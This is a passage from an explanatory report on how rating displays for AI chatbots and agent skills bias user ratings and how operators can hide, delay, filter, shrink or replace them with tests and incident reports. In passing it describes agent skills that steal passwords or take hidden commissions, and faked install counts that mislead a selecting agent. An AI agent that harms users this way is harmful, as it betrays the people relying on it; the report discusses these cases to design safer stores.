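A smaller test may be unable to rule out a large effect. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that showing comment and vote counts had no statistically significant effect on which Reddit posts people selected, but the uncertainty range around its estimate ran from a 23% fall in the odds of selection to a 63% rise.

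Simulating users does not remove the need for a large sample. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), AI-simulated readers voted on a comment about library hours that started with an up-vote, a down-vote or neither. Every reader up-voted the comment regardless of the starting vote. The model had learned that an early up-vote should attract more up-votes, but its simulated readers did not vote that way. An operator who relied on this simulation would have wrongly concluded that early votes do not influence real users.

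### Common ways for the test to fail

Some supposedly blind raters will have seen the score in a search result or a colleague's message. If 40% have, a true three-point effect will look like 1.8 points, and the operator will need about 7,300 raters per arm to detect it. Asking raters afterwards whether they saw the score helps to estimate how many did. Removing those raters from the blind arm would risk biasing the comparison, because people who look up scores may rate differently from those who don't.

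A model update during a test does less damage if both arms receive it at the same time. The comparison remains fair, but the displayed average then mixes ratings of the old and new versions. The operator should record the model version with every rating and analyse each version separately. In a before-and-after comparison, an update on the same day as the interface change can make the result useless.

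Hiding scores can also change who rates. The operator should compare how many people in each arm submit a rating, and how those people rated other products before the test. Even if the response rates are equal, the operator doesn't know what non-responders think. If 40% of users respond and 80% of their ratings are positive, the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. Manski recommends starting with this kind of range before adding assumptions to narrow it. The operator could instead narrow it with data by surveying a random sample of non-responders while the score is still hidden from them.

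## Choosing a change: hiding, delaying, filtering or reweighting ratings

An operator who finds that early ratings influence later ones has to decide whom to hide them from. Hiding them from people about to rate a product usually does less harm than hiding them from people about to choose one. If the fourth user of the contract chatbot doesn't see the 5.0 average when she rates it, she is more likely to report the false notice period, and the fifth user can still read the average before deciding whether to try the chatbot. If the operator hides the average from the fifth user instead, that user has to decide based on the chatbot's name and its place in the list.

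Arena already makes this separation, since its voters judge answers without seeing which model wrote them, while buyers see the ranking. The table shows what people would see under each main option.

| Change | Before rating, people see | Before choosing, people see | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the average on the rating form | No score | The full average | Stars in app and chatbot stores |
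| Delay display | No score until enough ratings arrive, then the average | The same | Products that launch together |
| Filter by type of user | Whatever the rating form shows | Ratings from people like them | Products that suit some users and not others |
| Shrink small samples | An average pulled towards that of a typical product | The same | Ranking products with few ratings |
| Correct votes statistically | The usual score, or none | A ranking based on corrected votes | Sites with full vote histories |
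| Give new products exposure | No change | Some new products in prominent places | Low-risk chatbots |
| Separate ratings by version | Ratings of the current version | The same, perhaps beside older ratings | Products whose model changes under the same name |
| Publish tests and incidents | Test results and incident reports | The same | Agent skills, and anything with access to private data |

The evidence for these changes comes from games, investment tips, quizzes, short videos and question-and-answer sites. Nobody has measured their effects on ratings of AI products.

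### Hiding the average from people about to rate

In October 2019, Steam, the main online store for PC games, began letting players review a game without being shown its earlier ratings, although the aim was to collect more reviews. Until then, players had to go back to a game's store page to review it, and the page showed what share of earlier reviews were positive. The update added a pop-up that let them review a game as they left it, without visiting the page, while buyers could still see the score there.

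Di Lizia compared about 6.4 million reviews of 249 popular games, written by the same 1.5 million people before and after the update. A game with a 10-point higher average was 5.4 percentage points more likely to get a positive review before the update, and 2.8 points more likely after it. The average had more influence on people who had played the game less or written fewer reviews.

This influence was mainly negative. Games with 60–70% positive reviews gained 13 points after the update, those with 70–80% gained 10, and those above 80% gained only 2. Di Lizia concludes that low averages had made reviewers harsher, while high averages had little effect. In the random-vote experiment on news comments, by contrast, only false up-votes had a lasting effect.

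The same update also began asking players for a review after about three hours of play, which could also explain part of this result. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. After the update, players wrote 4.25 times as many reviews just above the three-hour mark as just below it, and the gap in the share of positive reviews between the two groups widened by 6.6 points. The prompt may have led contented players to write reviews they would not otherwise have written.

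Di Lizia followed the same people over time, but a prompt can also change which games a person reviews. He found no extra rise in the number of reviews for low-rated games, and no sign that reviews became milder in tone, but neither check rules out the prompt as an explanation. If the prompt multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.9 for every game, a game at 85% would gain 6.6 points. Games at 65%, 75% and 95% would gain about 13, 10 and 2 points. Those three gains match Di Lizia's results, though the gain at 85% is larger than he found, and they would occur even if average ratings had never influenced anyone. The same multiplier would also reduce the 5.4-point effect to about 3.3 points for a game at 85%.

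So the Steam result is weaker evidence for hiding scores than it first appears. An operator could separate the two explanations by prompting everyone and showing the average to only a random half.

*From Audience to Evaluator* (Botelho, 2024) studied a cleaner change on a website where investment professionals anonymously rate one another's stock recommendations. The site hid a recommendation's first four ratings, then showed their average. Once the average was visible, new ratings were 54–63% closer to it. The shift was immediate, according to *We Follow The Herd When Ratings Are Used*, a summary of the research.

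In the simple model of social influence bias, this would put w, the weight on the displayed average, at roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The true figure may be lower, because a new rating tends to be slightly closer to an average of several ratings than to a single one, and because people who disagreed with the average may not have left a rating.

Fewer viewers left a rating when they could see a score. According to the summary, 10% rated when they saw no score and 4% when they saw one, while Botelho puts the fall at about 50%. Hiding the average could therefore give an operator more ratings as well as more independent ones.

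Only specialists resisted the influence of the visible average. The *Online Appendix for From Audience to Evaluator* defines specialists as people who had already recommended a stock in the same industry. Hiding scores kept the initial ratings independent, but Botelho found no evidence that those ratings were related to a recommendation's long-term performance.

Hiding the score at the rating step fails if raters remember it from the listing. This change also does nothing about a ranking that sends most new users to the early favourites, and it can't be applied to install counts, which have no separate rating step.

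### What ratings do for people who are choosing

*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment with 2,279 participants that tested whether ratings help people choose. Each participant had £2.50 and could either spend £1.70 of it to take one of two celebrity quizzes, earning £0.45 for every correct answer, or keep the money and do a counting task. The researchers called the quizzes Blue and Yellow and gave no hint of their difficulty.

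Some participants chose without seeing ratings. Others entered separate markets of 30 people, half under 30 and half over 50. People in each market arrived one at a time and saw each quiz's average star rating and number of ratings.

In one set of 14 markets, the Yellow quiz was easier for everyone, but most people who saw no ratings picked Blue. Ratings corrected this mistake. Among the last 15 people in each market, 73% of those who took a quiz chose Yellow, compared with 32% of those who saw no ratings, and average earnings were 14% higher. The ratings were informative about the quizzes because participants gave about half a star more for each extra pound they earned.

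In another set of 14 markets, Yellow suited younger people and Blue suited older ones. Ratings didn't change average earnings in these markets, but they made the markets differ more from one another. Yellow's share of late choices had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across the markets, twice what the researchers got by drawing groups at random from people who had seen no ratings. Later participants tended to favour Yellow in markets where more of the first 15 were young.

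If a chatbot invents clauses in everyone's leases, hiding its ratings from new users would probably hurt them. If it instead works well for lawyers but badly for tenants, a single average rating may not help either group.

### Delaying display until more ratings arrive

Delaying display of the average protects the first few ratings from its influence and makes it less noisy when it appears. Suppose ratings of a chatbot have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, slightly more than the 1.1 in Bohren and colleagues' experiment. The standard error of the average, its typical error from chance, is 1.2 divided by the square root of the number of ratings. The last column of the table assumes that once the average is visible, raters give it and their own view equal weight.

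| Operator first shows raters the average after | Standard error at that point, in stars | Standard error after 100 ratings, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rating | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| 5 ratings | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 25 ratings | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Never | – | 0.12 |

Waiting for five ratings before showing the average more than halves its error when it first appears, but makes only a small difference to the error after 100 ratings, because later raters still copy the average they see. Even 25 ratings are too few for close comparisons. If two chatbots deserve 4.2 and 4.0 stars and each has 25 independent ratings, the worse one will have the higher average about 28% of the time.

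Kontalexi and colleagues describe a permanent bias that arises when dissatisfied users defer to the average rating more than satisfied users do. Keeping the average off the rating form would remove this bias, but delaying its display would not.

In 14 further markets where tastes differed by age, Bohren and colleagues hid each quiz's score until it had five ratings. This neither raised earnings nor made the markets more alike. The first quiz to reach five ratings was the only one with a visible score, and later participants tended to choose it.

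That gave an advantage to whichever quiz looked more appealing. When no ratings were visible, two-thirds of buyers picked Blue. If each buyer chose independently at that rate and left a rating, Blue would reach five ratings first about 86% of the time. In an AI store, a catchy name could have the same effect. The researchers expect that markets would vary less if both scores appeared together. An operator could arrange this by releasing the scores for a group of new products on the same day.

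They also report that delay removed the influence of early participants' ages. The evidence for this is thin, since the uncertainty range around the estimate includes an effect as large as the one without delay.

Many products may never reach a high threshold. In the two GPT directories described earlier, most of the rated GPTs had fewer than ten ratings, so a threshold of 25 would have hidden nearly all the scores.

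### Filtering by type of user

Showing each age group its own ratings worked much better than delaying ratings. In markets of the same kind, the last 15 participants earned 13% more with separate averages for under-30s and over-50s than with a single average for everyone.

Personal recommendations raised earnings about as much as filtered ratings did. Bohren and colleagues predicted each person's earnings from their age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk, then recommended a quiz, and 91% of people followed the advice. Earnings were about £0.31 higher than with no ratings, compared with a gain of £0.35 for late participants who saw filtered ratings. But the researchers had built the prediction from people who chose to take a quiz, and they never recommended the counting task. People who took the right quiz earned less with the recommendation than with filtered ratings, perhaps because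 some followed it when they would have done better to decline the quiz.

The researchers also knew to group ratings by age, because they had designed the quizzes around it. An operator would have to find out whether the contract chatbot's ratings differ more between lawyers and tenants, between countries or between types of lease. Grouping by the wrong characteristic makes each average noisier without making it more relevant. With five equal groups, the standard error of each group's average is 2.2 times that of the pooled average.

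Some people will ignore the filter. About a third of those who saw different age-specific averages for the two quizzes chose the quiz their own age group had rated lower. Filtering works best for large stores and leaderboards such as SEAL Showdown, because they have enough ratings to divide among groups.

### Shrinking small samples towards a prior

An operator can also stop a product from topping the list on three ratings by treating every new product as if it already had some average ones. This starting assumption is called a prior, and the adjusted score is

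(m × prior average + n × product's own average) / (m + n)

where n is the product's number of ratings and m is the number of ratings the prior counts for.

Suppose the typical chatbot in a store averages 4.0 and the operator sets m at 10. The contract chatbot's 5.0 from three ratings becomes (40 + 15)/13, or 4.23. A rival's 4.4 from 200 ratings becomes 4.38, so the rival ranks higher.

*Balancing Producer Fairness and Efficiency via Prior-Weighted Rating System Design* (Ma, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) simulated a market using viewing data from a video-sharing platform, counting a video as liked if someone watched at least 40% of it. Moving from no prior to a weak one reduced the difference in exposure between equally good products by 30%, but also reduced customers' success in finding good products by 10%.

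The weak prior did not stop early luck from compounding. Among the best products, those liked by all of their first four customers were later chosen more than six times as often as those liked by only one. A very strong prior removed this gap by making ratings almost irrelevant, but it nearly tripled the loss from poor choices.

Shrinkage is slow to expose bad products. With the prior above, a chatbot whose first five users all give it one star still shows an adjusted score of 3.0. That delay would be unacceptable for an agent skill that steals passwords. An operator can reduce the problem by using the adjusted score only for ranking and showing users the actual ratings.

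Shrinkage also assumes that ratings are independent. Ma and colleagues' simulated customers chose products by their ratings but never copied those ratings when giving their own. If real users do copy, the formula will count each copied five-star rating as new evidence, so shrinkage works best with a blind rating form.

### Correcting votes after people cast them

Liu and colleagues' statistical adjustment gives more weight to votes that go against the visible majority and to votes for items lower on the page. In one of their examples, two answers each get three up-votes and three down-votes. The answer whose up-votes all came first gets the lower estimate, because its down-votes went against a favourable score.

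They tested this on 120 communities from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Since nobody knew the answers' true quality, they used the sentiment of readers' comments and helpfulness scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o as substitutes. In about three-quarters of the communities, the corrected ranking matched these measures better than both the raw votes and an older correction method did.

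The corrected ranking still agreed poorly with GPT-4o's scores. In the politics community, it put about 63% of pairs of answers in the same order as GPT-4o, compared with 54% for raw votes and 50% for a coin toss. GPT-4o also read the comments before scoring, so the two substitutes for quality were not independent.

For an operator, the main difficulty is getting the data. The method needs the full history of votes and positions, and Liu and colleagues had no record of people who read an answer without voting. The method could also help someone attack a competitor, because a few false down-votes on a popular skill would go against the majority and so get extra weight. The correction therefore suits a site that already removes fake votes and has years of records.

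### Giving new products a chance

None of these adjustments helps a good product that nobody tries. Two theoretical papers examine how a platform can persuade people to try uncertain options when each would rather let others go first. In *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014), the platform knows how earlier customers fared but gives each new one only a recommendation. In *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018), the platform recommends some products it is still learning about along with products it knows to be good. Customers can't tell which kind they have been recommended, so they follow the advice as long as it is good often enough.

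For example, suppose 30 of 100 new chatbots are good, and users will try a chatbot only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The operator has tested half of them and found 15 good and 35 bad, so 15 of the 50 untested ones are also good. If the operator recommends the 15 known good chatbots and 37 of the untested ones, about half of its recommendations will be good, and users should still follow them. If it recommends all 50 untested ones along with the 15 good ones, the share falls to 46% and users should stop.

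Many users would then try a bad chatbot so that later users could avoid it, without having agreed to this. An operator could be more open about this by reserving some places in the list for products marked "new", though fewer people might try them. Hiding scores on the rating form would produce more ratings from the same number of viewers. At the rates reported for the investment site, collecting 25 ratings would take about 250 viewers with no visible score and 625 with one.

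This approach suits free chatbots that do little harm when they fail, but not agent skills, where a single trial may give a stranger access to someone's email.

### When the model changes under the same name

An AI product can get much better or worse overnight while keeping its name and its ratings. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 ratings averaging 4.5, then switches to a new model whose ratings average 3.0. After 500 ratings of the new model, the chatbot's lifetime average will still be 4.43.

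Apple used to reset an app's average rating every time the developer released an update. It ended the policy in mid-2017, and *Platform design and innovation incentives* (Leyden, 2025) found that developers then released updates about 35% more often. The resets had most discouraged updates to highly rated apps, whose developers had the most to lose, while developers of poorly rated apps could escape a bad score by releasing an update. Average ratings and the number of new ratings both rose after the policy ended.

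Apple's new rule let developers choose whether to reset their ratings. This removed the penalty for fixing a bug, but it also let a developer discard a bad score, or keep a good one after the product got worse. An operator should therefore decide when ratings reset, rather than leave the choice to developers. Resetting at every version would be impractical for a product like Cursor's Composer, which can have a new version every five hours.

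A less drastic option is to keep the old average as a prior. If the old 4.5 counts for only 20 ratings, 60 new ratings averaging 3.0 bring the displayed score down to about 3.4. A store could do this whenever a model changes and show the lifetime average separately, much as Steam shows a 30-day score beside the lifetime one. The operator also needs to know when a model has changed, which is difficult if the chatbot's developer rents the model from another company. Running the same test leases every week would catch some of these changes.

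Theory suggests that people can cope with changing quality if they know to expect it. *Social Learning in non-stationary environments* (Boursier, Perchet and Scarsini, 2020) shows that customers' average loss from out-of-date beliefs is at most proportional to η ln(2/η), where η is the chance that quality changes between one customer and the next. If quality changes ten times as often, from once per 1,000 customers to once per 100, this bound rises only sevenfold. The result assumes that customers read the whole history of reviews and that some keep buying. Customers who don't realise that quality can change do worse.

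Steam's review prompt shows how a rating display can fail to reflect a change even when reviews keep arriving. Chen and colleagues looked for downturns in reviews that players wrote in their first two hours with a game, then checked how often a rating label with fixed percentage boundaries responded. For reviews just above the three-hour mark, the label responded to 42% of the downturns before the prompt and 12% afterwards. For reviews just below the mark, the share rose from 41% to 47%.

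This is partly because the prompt pushed scores closer to 100%, where they move less. The same small change in the odds of a positive review shifts a score of 95% less than a third as far as a score of 80%. Faults that developers acknowledged still lowered the overall score, by 2.9 points compared with 1.0 before the prompt. An operator that starts prompting for reviews should therefore recalibrate its labels, although more sensitive labels will also produce more false alarms.

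### Showing tests and incidents instead of votes

To judge safety, the operator needs evidence from people or tools that can detect the fault. The money-radar skill would keep its high score under every method above, because its users could not detect its hidden commissions.

A listing could instead state that the contract chatbot invented a clause in six of 200 test leases, with the date and model version. A reader could then estimate that the true rate for similar leases is between about 1% and 6%, which star ratings don't make possible. Testing costs money and has to be repeated whenever the model changes. Developers may also tune their products to a known test, so the operator should keep some of the leases secret.

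Incident reports cover failures that tests miss, but averaging them into the star rating would hide them. If a skill has 200 ratings averaging 4.5 and one user gives it a single star because it stole her passwords, the average falls to 4.48. The operator should therefore keep serious reports out of the star system and show them without waiting for a threshold. Rivals could file false reports, so the listing should show which ones the operator has confirmed.

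Readers also need to know how many uses an incident count covers. Ten incidents in a million uses is a far better record than two in a thousand. A new product's lack of incidents means little, since 300 uses without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

A chatbot's page can show test results beside the star ratings, because users' tastes still matter for tone and layout. For agent skills, there is a good case for replacing the install count with test results, because people have easily faked the count. But scanners disagree with one another, and a skill can change after passing a test, so the listing should also state what the skill can access. Users can then judge how much damage it could do if the test was wrong.

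Showing people the evidence may not be enough to change what they do. In the experiment on warning labels, telling people that a chatbot might flatter them made little difference to how convinced they were by it. An operator that finds a skill stealing passwords should remove it, and use less serious findings to decide how high a skill ranks.

AI agents need the same evidence as separate items, rather than the single combined score that Silverfort's agent saw. A registry could send them the test results, permissions and confirmed incidents, and leave out the popularity count. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would then choose safer skills.
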